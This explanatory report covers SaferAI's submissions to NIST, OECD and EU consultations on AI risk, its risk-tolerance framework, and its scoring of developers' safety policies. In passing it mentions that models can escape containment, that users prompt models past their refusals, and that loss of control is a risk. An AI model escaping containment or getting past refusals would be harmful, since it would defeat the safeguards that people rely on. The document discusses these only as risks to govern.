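# SaferAI's submissions to government consultations on AI risk

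## What SaferAI is and how it thinks AI risk should be managed

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI. Siméon Campos founded it in 2023. Its staff want AI developers to treat severe risks roughly as nuclear operators and aircraft makers treat theirs. Someone would decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and the developer would estimate the risk a model poses and hold the model back if the estimate exceeds that level. SaferAI's staff research how to make such estimates and try to persuade governments to ask for them.

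One way to reach governments is through a public consultation, in which a public body publishes questions or a draft and invites written answers. US agencies often start with a request for information (RFI) to gather evidence before drafting anything. Public bodies don't have to follow the answers they get, so a submission has influence only if officials find its evidence or wording useful. Outsiders have trouble tracing that influence because, when a final text contains something SaferAI asked for, other respondents may have asked for it too, or officials may have already planned to include it.

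SaferAI answered a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency, in February 2024. It sat on the OECD task force that drafted a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. It also took part in drafting the EU Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. The NIST answer is a signed text, so anyone can check what SaferAI asked for. Members of a task force or drafting group can argue over the wording, which is probably worth more than submitting a written answer, but the text is collective, and outsiders usually can't tell who pushed for which sentence.

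### The people

SaferAI aims to encourage safer AI systems through better risk management, according to Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects. Chloé Touzet, who spent five years as a researcher at the OECD before joining, runs policy. James Gealy runs standards work. He previously spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, according to the OECD's *James Gealy* page, including work on the testing and launch of cargo craft for the International Space Station. He also works on AI standards at CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC, the European and international standards bodies. Malcolm Murray, a former managing vice president at the advisory firm Gartner, leads research.

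Campos came from EffiSciences, a French organisation he co-founded that trained students in AI safety. In April 2025, SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025) still listed him as chief executive. The OECD's undated *Siméon Campos* page lists him as founder and board member. Henry Papadatos, previously managing director, became executive director in November 2025, according to Stackforce's copy of his CV, *Henry Papadatos*. Campos probably moved to the board around then, though neither page dates his move. The CV also lists Papadatos as a member of the OECD task force and of one of the EU Code's expert working groups.

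Adam Gleave, who made a grant to SaferAI through Manifund, thought it had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management. He also worried that its leaders were inexperienced and were taking on too many kinds of project at once. According to Manifund's description, AI companies lobby hard against safety standards, and many of SaferAI's initiatives may fail even if it carries them out well. SaferAI has not published a full list of its funders, whom it describes as institutions and private donors from the wider AI safety field.

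### The framework, step by step

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method. It is a research paper rather than a government submission, and was written for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It came out a year after the NIST filing, so its details can't be assumed to apply to that filing.

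By then several developers had published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. (SaferAI also grades these frameworks; Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve.) Campos and colleagues were struck by how little the frameworks drew on existing risk management literature. Above all, the frameworks had no well-defined risk tolerance.

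**Identifying risks.** The developer starts with the risks already in the literature and may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. People inside and outside the company then probe the model without a fixed list of dangers, to catch things the planners missed. The paper calls this open-ended red teaming. It gives the example of long context length, which means that a model can take in very long documents. Such a model may pick up dangerous biology from papers a user pastes in, even if it never learned it in training.

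For each serious risk, the developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step scenario that leads from something the AI can do to an actual harm. Nuclear engineers already do this with event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initiating event, and fault trees, which work back from a disaster to its causes.

Setting a **risk tolerance** means deciding what level of risk to accept, ideally stated as the probability of a harm of a given size over a given period. When the size of the harm can't be quantified, Campos and colleagues allow the tolerance to be a probability for a described scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

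SaferAI thinks regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Its model is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. No regulator has done this for AI, so for now SaferAI asks developers to state a tolerance themselves, after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. It argues for doing this now because a developer that releases a model with safeguards has already accepted some level of risk without telling anyone what that level is.

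No one can directly measure whether a model meets a risk tolerance such as "1% per year", so the developer needs indicators it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) measures how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a test of cyberattack skill. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold that the safeguard must meet if the model reaches the KRI threshold. Given any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, the risk model determines the third.

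**Mitigating.** The developer adds safeguards strong enough to reach the KCI threshold. Containment measures prevent theft of the model and, for some risks, stop the model itself from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limit what users can do with it. Once a model is clearly able to cause serious harm, the developer also needs positive evidence that it won't, obtained through what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes. In early 2025 they knew of none that gave strong guarantees for large language models, so they asked developers for a credible plan to develop one. If the developer cannot reach the KCI threshold, development stops until it can.

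**Assigning responsibility.** Each risk has an owner, a named senior manager who is accountable for it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these owners but owns no risks, because someone with a launch deadline is badly placed to judge whether the launch is safe. A board committee oversees senior management, and auditors who report to the board check that the process is followed in practice. Staff need a way to report problems anonymously. The company also discloses its risks, governance and incidents to outsiders.

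Most of this can happen before the final training run. Developers can roughly predict a model's abilities from the computing power used to train it, so they can build safeguards ahead of time and leave only measurement and red teaming for the end. This has a commercial benefit, because starting the safety process after the model is finished can delay its release.

### One example with numbers

Campos and colleagues give an example that they label fictional. The tolerance is a 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million. (They wrote "below $500M", which looks like a slip.) The KRI is the model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The KCI is the developer's security against theft of the model, on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND. Once the model reaches the KRI threshold of 60%, the developer must meet the KCI threshold of level 3 to keep the risk within the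 tolerance.

The same score might call for level 4 under a stricter tolerance, say 0.1%, or only level 2 under a laxer one. These two variations are invented for this report to illustrate the three-way relationship.

The example covers only theft. Level 3 security would not stop a criminal who pays for access and uses prompts to get past the model's refusals, so a real policy would also need a deployment KCI. It is also unclear whether the 1% applies to all developers together or to each one. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as what society accepts from AI systems in aggregate, but they also describe it as a budget that a developer divides among its models' capabilities. If ten developers each ran an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one such loss would be nearly 10% a year.

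### Why a capability threshold is not enough

Most frontier safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, usually measured by tests, at which stronger safeguards are required. In SaferAI's terms, a capability threshold is the most important kind of KRI threshold, but it isn't tied to a level of risk. Without the risk tolerance, the example above would only commit the developer to level 3 security at 60% on Cybench. An outsider couldn't tell whether the yearly chance of a $500 million loss under that commitment was 0.1% or 20%, and the developer might not know either.

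*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A test score is an input to a risk model, which should output a likelihood and an amount of harm.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of an attack from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In a made-up example, twenty criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected damage is $2 million a year. If a new AI model doubles both the number of attempts each group makes and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $8 million. If the model also makes crime easy enough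 to attract twenty more groups, it rises to $16 million, even though the model's test score is the same.

The same gap affects safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that unless the risk is measured, nobody can work out how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is sufficient. SaferAI's own framework has a milder version of this fault. In a forum summary, SaferAI admitted that thresholds should combine capabilities with deployment conditions, such as how many copies of a model are running, and said it had left those conditions out to keep the framework close to developers' current practice.

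### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The obvious objection is that the numbers don't exist, because nobody has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to work out a yearly rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) contrasts safety engineers, who usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of their plant, with AI labs, which have benchmarks. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to work with.

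Campos and colleagues concede much of this, writing that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. SaferAI replied more fully in December 2025, arguing in the papers by Murray's and Touzet's teams that experts can make disciplined estimates where data are missing. The precedent is the nuclear industry. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post presenting the work, dates that industry's shift to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic application of probabilistic methods to reactor safety.

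Experts estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to a language model could develop a particular kind of malware, assuming that a specified task is the hardest the model can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss one another's reasons and then estimate again. A computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges and runs them through the scenario to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

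Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical prediction, even a poor one, can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage fits almost any outcome. One of their models predicts that once language models master a test called BountyBench, ransomware attempts per attacker will increase substantially, enough for security firms to notice. They admit that checking such predictions is messy because AI abilities and criminal activity are changing at the same time.

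In a small check of the procedure, the researchers included three false figures in a set of twelve, and a cybersecurity expert who reviewed the set objected to all three. The main trial, in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, was less reassuring. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to estimate a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored it. The team also had a language model act as the experts, and its estimates of the increase in total risk could differ from the human ones by more than a factor of ten.

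A spread that wide makes it hard to compare risk estimates with a tolerance, as SaferAI wants to do. If the tolerance is 1% a year and credible estimates run from 0.3% to 3%, the comparison can't show whether the risk is within the tolerance. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. It publishes them so that other experts can find the particular step they disagree with. That seems a fair reason to publish the numbers, though they seem a weak basis for regulation so far.

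Cyberattacks are also easier to assess with this method, because they happen constantly and leave records. The method is weaker for rarer and larger harms. Murray and colleagues say it probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events account for most of the damage, and they want those events modelled separately. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected that loss of control over an AI system is very different from the nuclear case, and the reply accepted the objection.

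SaferAI's researchers do not want to rely on probabilities alone for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, under which the operator must show that a system meets fixed safety criteria in specified scenarios. AI developers can't yet offer much evidence of this kind, because training produces their models' inner workings, which no engineer designs part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

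## The February 2024 response to NIST

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required NIST to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for testing AI systems. On 21 December NIST (2023) published a request for information to help with this work. Anyone could send up to 25 pages by 2 February 2024. NIST preferred specific, actionable suggestions over general statements about the challenges.

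### What NIST asked

The request covered AI safety and security, synthetic content such as deepfakes, and international technical standards. The questions closest to SaferAI's work were about safety and security, where NIST had to produce three things.

One was a generative AI companion to NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST asked how companies should change their governance, what should count as an incident, and what checks might take place before an application reaches the public. It also asked how to divide responsibility for risk among a model's developer, the companies that deploy it and the people who use it.

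NIST also had to write guidance on evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm. It wanted ways to measure whether a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, or helps hackers find and exploit software flaws. It also asked whether test methods would stay valid over time and across industries.

The last item was guidance on red-teaming, which means probing a system for harmful behaviour. NIST asked what red-teaming misses, who should be on the team, and whether to test the model alone or the finished product. It also asked how outsiders could test systems without exposing a company's trade secrets, and whether small firms could afford red-teaming.

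NIST's suggested topics did not include how much risk is acceptable. But NIST described its lists as non-exhaustive, and a respondent could easily raise the question under governance.

SaferAI's comment, dated 2 February 2024, is one of about 240 entries on NIST's list of comments received. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also responded, as did Greenpeace USA, a nurses' union and a group of twenty US states. A search found no copy of SaferAI's comment, so its recommendations are unknown.

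### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibilities, works out what could go wrong in its setting, measures those risks, and deals with them in order of priority. NIST defines risk by the probability and size of a harm, as SaferAI does.

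The framework lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Its "govern" function lists, as one outcome, that an organisation has procedures to decide how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance". Suppose two developers each estimate that their new model carries a 2% yearly chance of enabling a major cyberattack. The first tolerates 1% and holds its model back, while the second tolerates 5% and releases its model. Both have used the framework as intended, though the two models pose the same danger to the public.

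The nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2024) objected in *FLI Response to NIST* that a developer could comply with the framework without doing much about a serious risk, so long as it documented the risk and judged it acceptable to itself. The people who would bear most of the harm have no part in that judgement. The institute asked NIST to add criteria for tolerable risk that take account of individuals, communities and society, and to apply them in the generative AI companion as well.

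It also called for red lines, meaning limits that would force a developer to halt or repair a project. NIST would define a minimum set and developers would add their own. The limits would be fixed in advance because a company close to a profitable launch will be tempted to move them. The institute's red lines covered fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material as well as catastrophic harm, so they reached well beyond the extreme risks that SaferAI concentrates on.

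The institute put the main responsibility for AI risk on developers. They know how they trained the model and what safeguards it has, and they often keep this information from everyone else, so their customers can't be expected to manage the risk as well. There are also only a handful of major developers, which makes them easier to oversee than the companies and people using their models. Controlling misuse by individual users might require intrusive surveillance. But the institute also favoured a liability regime in which everyone in the chain could be answerable for harm.

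This is a good diagnosis, but the institute offered no figure for tolerable risk and no method for calculating one. NIST would have had to work out both, and the estimates needed to apply such a figure were hardly available in early 2024. Enforcement was also difficult because use of the framework is voluntary. To address this, the institute proposed that NIST independently evaluate companies and certify those that complied, which would give them something to show customers and the public.

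In *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) put more weight on proportionality, asking for burdens proportionate to a system's impact and for developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. They addressed only what the executive order called dual-use foundation models, broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but GovAI notes on its page for the response that the views are their own.

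Proportionality is compatible with a fixed tolerance, because it helps determine how much testing and paperwork a developer owes, while the tolerance determines when the result is bad enough to stop. But someone still has to define "an acceptable level", and if the developer does, the Future of Life Institute's complaint applies again. The same three researchers addressed the question directly in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, also from 2024.

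Business groups were happier with the framework as it stood. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) praised NIST's earlier work and warned against a one-size-fits-all approach. This objection has some merit against a single risk tolerance for all AI, because the framework is meant for both banks screening loan applications and companies training frontier models, and one number could hardly suit both. It is a much weaker objection to a tolerance for a few catastrophic outcomes from the most capable models, because the potential victims are the same whichever company made the model.

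The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that developers of dual-use foundation models have incident response plans, with thresholds for acting on dangerous capabilities. The capabilities it named were weapons-related knowledge, cyberattack skill and the ability to act autonomously. Developers can check thresholds like these with tests, which is easier than estimating the yearly chance of a disaster. But like other capability thresholds, these thresholds aren't tied to a level of risk.

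### What NIST published

NIST posted a draft of the companion on 29 April 2024 and invited comments. SaferAI does not appear on NIST's list of commenters, although the Future of Life Institute and GovAI do. In *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI*, GovAI pointed out that some AI developers had not yet adopted some of the recommended actions, including setting their own risk tolerance levels. It suggested sorting the actions by how mature an organisation's risk management was.

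NIST published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), in July 2024. It describes twelve risks, including help with weapons, invented facts, biased output and environmental damage, and suggests actions for managing them.

NIST set no risk tolerance in the profile. In NIST's usage, a "profile" applies the framework to a particular setting according to the user's own requirements, resources and risk tolerance. NIST had therefore continued to leave risk tolerance to the user, which the Future of Life Institute wanted to change.

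Some of the suggested actions do come close to what the institute wanted:

- Set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and review them when deciding whether to deploy.
- Before developing a highly capable model, write a plan for testing it periodically for dangerous weapons-related or cyberattack abilities, and for responding to the results.
- Ask the communities affected which uses are unacceptable.
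- Revisit the organisation's risk tolerance to account for unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening.
- Prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk.

A developer that did all five would be much better off than one that did none. But NIST attached no figures to these actions, so the developer would decide the minimum threshold and which risks are unacceptable. It could set a very lax threshold and truthfully report meeting it. The plan to halt is probably the most useful of the five, because it at least makes the developer think about stopping before it has a finished product to sell.

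On accountability, NIST suggested protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety. It also suggested policies for independent evaluation, with the type and robustness proportional to the risks identified. This language is closer to that of the GovAI researchers than to that of the Future of Life Institute, which wanted government testers or government-approved ones.

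NIST also limited the profile to risks for which evidence already existed in mid-2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, for instance, it cited studies in which language models of the time gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. This is a sensible way to keep the guidance grounded, but it makes the profile a poor place to set a risk tolerance in advance, as SaferAI's researchers later proposed.

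NIST wrote that the profile drew on comments from several requests for information and on a public working group on generative AI. The February comments therefore plausibly had some effect, but nothing in NIST's statement connects SaferAI's comment to any particular action.

### Later rounds, and the end of the order

The argument about thresholds continued over AI 800-1, a set of guidelines on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models from the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, objected to a recommendation that developers stop development if a model displays significant misuse risk. It argued that the same attitude towards earlier technologies would have prevented much of American industry from developing, and that only Congress has the authority to regulate AI development. NIST's guidance was voluntary, which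 weakens the second objection. The first reflects a real disagreement about how to weigh lost benefits against possible harm, and a stated risk tolerance would at least require both sides to say where they would draw the line.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the draft was too vague. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* asked for risk thresholds with specific, quantitative measures, and for third parties to review them. It also warned that evaluations could give a false sense of security because so much about AI capabilities is uncertain. That warning slightly weakens the case for quantitative thresholds, since a precise threshold is only as useful as the measurement compared with it. This is presumably one reason MIRI wanted outside review.

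The Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and in June the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. The generative AI profile stayed in place. NIST's catalogue entry for it, which credits Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), was still online in December 2025 and still described the framework as voluntary. Revoking the order removed the instruction that had led NIST to produce the profile, but companies' legal position didn't change because they had never been required to follow the profile.

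NIST later asked for information on the security of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for people. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised the answers filed in March 2026. Respondents most often wanted practical controls, such as giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, monitoring it as it runs, and being able to undo its actions. They also asked for fixed rules enforced outside the model and closer human oversight where the risk is higher. A level of acceptable risk was not among the most common requests. It is unclear whether SaferAI answered this request or commented on the AI 800-1 drafts.

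SaferAI also has another channel to NIST. In February 2024, the month of its comment, NIST (2024) named it among the first members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up to work on the science of AI safety. Other members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, companies whose practices SaferAI wants to change. NIST still listed SaferAI as a member in October 2026, by which time the group had become the NIST AI Consortium. The membership lists show that SaferAI had access to NIST, but not what it argued there.

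## The OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort on AI governance, at their summit in Japan in May 2023. By the end of the year they had agreed on a package of four things, which *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists as an OECD report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, some joint projects and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code is voluntary and has eleven actions:

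1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using red-teaming and independent outside tests among other methods.
2. After release, look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and deal with them.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
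6. Secure models and data against outsiders and against the organisation's own staff.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on safety and on reducing harm to society.
9. Prioritise systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
11. Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

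Action 1 is the closest to SaferAI's concerns. It covers risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. Developers are supposed to test their systems and fix problems so that the systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The action does not define "unreasonable", so each developer has to supply its own definition, much as under NIST's framework.

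### From the code to a questionnaire

The code alone did not show which companies were following it. Italy held the G7 presidency in 2024 and wanted more organisations to adopt the code, so the G7's digital and technology working group asked the OECD to find a way to monitor its use. The OECD drafted a set of questions with help from companies, universities, civil society groups and research institutes. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries, ranging from developers of advanced AI to firms that audit AI systems, tested the draft between July and September 2024. The OECD then planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes and shorten it where possible.

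The OECD (2025) launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025 as the first global framework of its kind. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had committed to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). That April, the OECD published the first batch of reports, which came from 19 companies according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

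Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) simplified the form for small firms, sorted the questions by whether an organisation builds models, builds applications or only deploys them, and updated it for AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. That is good for participation, but few of these organisations could build a model capable of the harms in Action 1. The published list of pledges did not include Anthropic, which reported in the first round, or Meta, which had helped to design the framework. Meta is also missing from the list of first reporters in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

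### SaferAI's part

The OECD's page *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists SaferAI among the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework, and Manifund also mentions its membership. Fourteen of the others are companies or divisions of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The remaining two are DFKI, a German AI research centre, and LNE, France's national measurement laboratory. SaferAI seems to have been the only member whose main work was pressing AI developers to manage risk better.

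A search found no written SaferAI contribution to the task force, but it did not cover SaferAI's own website. What SaferAI argued for in the task force is unknown.

In July 2024 the OECD also opened a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, with questions such as whether thresholds based on computing power are appropriate and what developers should have to do when a system exceeds a threshold. Neither SaferAI nor anyone known to work there is among the named participants, though SaferAI could have been one of the two anonymous ones.

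SaferAI contributed to the expert survey that ran alongside the consultation. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report that 166 of the 379 experts they invited took part, rating their agreement with up to 98 statements. Papadatos is one of the 54 who agreed to be named, but the researchers did not publish individual answers. They also thank Campos, Papadatos and Gealy for feedback and support.

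On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the experts agreed most with the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and disagreed most with letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). Both results are in line with SaferAI's views, but its more specific ideas got less support. About a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.08 on the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, which is roughly the core of SaferAI's method, while everyone else averaged 0.70. If the companies on the task force felt the same way, SaferAI would have had trouble getting a question about risk tolerance into the framework.

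On the day the framework launched, Murray spoke on a panel about the case for and against thresholds, according to OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). The OECD's blog post about the session, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (not the paper of the same title by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung), summarises the discussion without attributing views to speakers. Participants doubted that anyone could copy aviation's precise probabilities, partly because frontier models are new, keep changing and have many uses. Someone replied that nuclear power was also new when its industry started discussing thresholds. SaferAI's researchers like the nuclear precedent, so the reply could have come from Murray, but it could also have come from an official from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency who was on the same panel, or from someone else.

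### What the OECD asked developers

OECD's *Pilot phase* (2024) contains the questions from the 2024 pilot, and OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains those from the 2025 launch version. The comparison below covers the subjects closest to SaferAI's work.

| Subject | Pilot, 2024 | Launch version, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds and risk tolerance | No direct question; asks how the organisation defines or classifies risks, such as unreasonable ones | Nearly the same question, and still nothing direct |
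| Quantitative metrics | Which metrics the organisation uses, and what the limitations of its quantitative evaluations are | Whether it uses quantitative or qualitative metrics, and with what caveats |
| Timing of evaluations | At which checkpoints they take place | No separate question |
| Using other organisations' incident reports | Yes or no, with room to explain | Yes or no |
| Receiving incident reports from outsiders | Yes or no, with room to explain | Kept, as part of a question on outside expertise |
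| Sharing information about incidents | How the organisation shares it, and whether it does so publicly | Kept, as a single question |
| Supporting documents | A request for links after each action | No such request |

The most important change is to the question on metrics. In the pilot, the OECD invited developers to name their metrics, such as the score on a particular hacking test. In 2025, a developer could answer the question by saying only that it uses both kinds of metric and that all of them are imperfect, which would give readers nothing to compare with another developer's answer.

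The OECD left the questions about incidents mostly unchanged. But it didn't ask in either version how many incidents a developer had, or how quickly the developer reported them.

Both versions also include a question about how the developer tests whether a system is fit to move beyond the development stage. To answer properly, a developer needs some idea of what a failing result looks like, but the OECD didn't ask developers to state one. A developer could therefore describe its testing at length without disclosing any level of danger at which it would stop.

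There is no evidence that SaferAI caused any of these changes. The OECD had said it would streamline the text after the pilot, which probably explains most of them. The change on metrics even went against SaferAI's later research, in which it argued that developers should give more numbers.

### Taking developers at their word

The 2025 form ends with a box that the developer ticks to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The form doesn't provide for anyone else to check them, so a developer with poor safeguards and a good communications team could file an impressive report. Journalists, employees and rivals can hold a company to its published answers, but they can only catch the false or exaggerated claims that they are able to check.

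Business at OECD (2025), which represents companies' views to the organisation, welcomed the framework in April 2025. It liked that companies report voluntarily in a common format, which it thought would spread good practice and make their safeguards easier to compare. It also favoured consistent expectations across countries, which help companies that operate in several. The statement contains no argument against mandatory reporting, and most of these benefits would be at least as large if reporting were compulsory. For example, a common format makes comparison easier only among the companies that choose to report. Business at OECD did not make what is probably the better argument for voluntary reporting, that companies will be more candid if no regulator can punish them for their answers.

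Reporting also has some benefit inside the companies. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants said that preparing a report had helped them. The ministry presents the framework as a way to build skills and coordination within an organisation. This seems plausible, since whoever prepares the report has to ask each team what it does.

The OECD published its analysis of the first reports in September 2025. Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, drew what they called preliminary insights from 20 submissions, though the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page puts the number at 25. The OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, including adversarial testing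 and AI tools that help them understand how models behave. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reported that larger developers tended to have more advanced systems for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and gave information to clients directly in contracts.

These findings describe what companies reported about themselves. The difference between large and small developers may be real, or it may arise because large companies have more staff to write about their risk assessments. The developers who volunteered to report are probably not typical.

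### SaferAI's own scores

As an outside evaluator, SaferAI grades developers on their published safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Each policy received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed all 780. The team published its reasons, with quotations, so that a company that disagrees with a score can respond to the specific reasons for it.

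Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The study gives that last figure as both 54% and 51%. The difference comes from the risk analysis group, where the best combined score is 39% in the summary and 28% in the results. But 28% is OpenAI's own score for the group, and other companies scored higher on several of the group's criteria. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% on one where OpenAI scored 10%. The best combined score should therefore be above 28%, so 54% is probably the right total.

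All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users may get past a model's refusals. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and none committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

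All six authors, including Campos and Papadatos, give SaferAI as their affiliation, so SaferAI scored the companies against a standard that its own leaders had helped to write. A company that manages risk well by some other method would lose marks. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%. The team discloses this, but it is still a reason to discount that result a little. The team calls its standard aspirational, and a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires.

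The scores also depend on which documents were assessed. SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered everything that companies made public, but this time the team scored only formal policies because it wanted to know what companies had committed to. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, looked at a wider range of safety practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. Some of SaferAI's scores are also out of date. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

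Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI appear in both the OECD's analysis and SaferAI's. Both analyses can be right, because a company may have improved a great deal and still be far from the standards of a nuclear plant. SaferAI's approach is more useful for accountability, because it has a fixed standard and names the companies that miss it. But Stelling and colleagues also had to work from documents that the companies wrote, and they could not check whether a company keeps its promises or whether its safeguards work. They do mention that xAI broke a commitment to share evaluation results when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. That omission was publicly visible, but outsiders will usually have no way of knowing if a company skips an internal test or overrules its safety staff.

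## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice details one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

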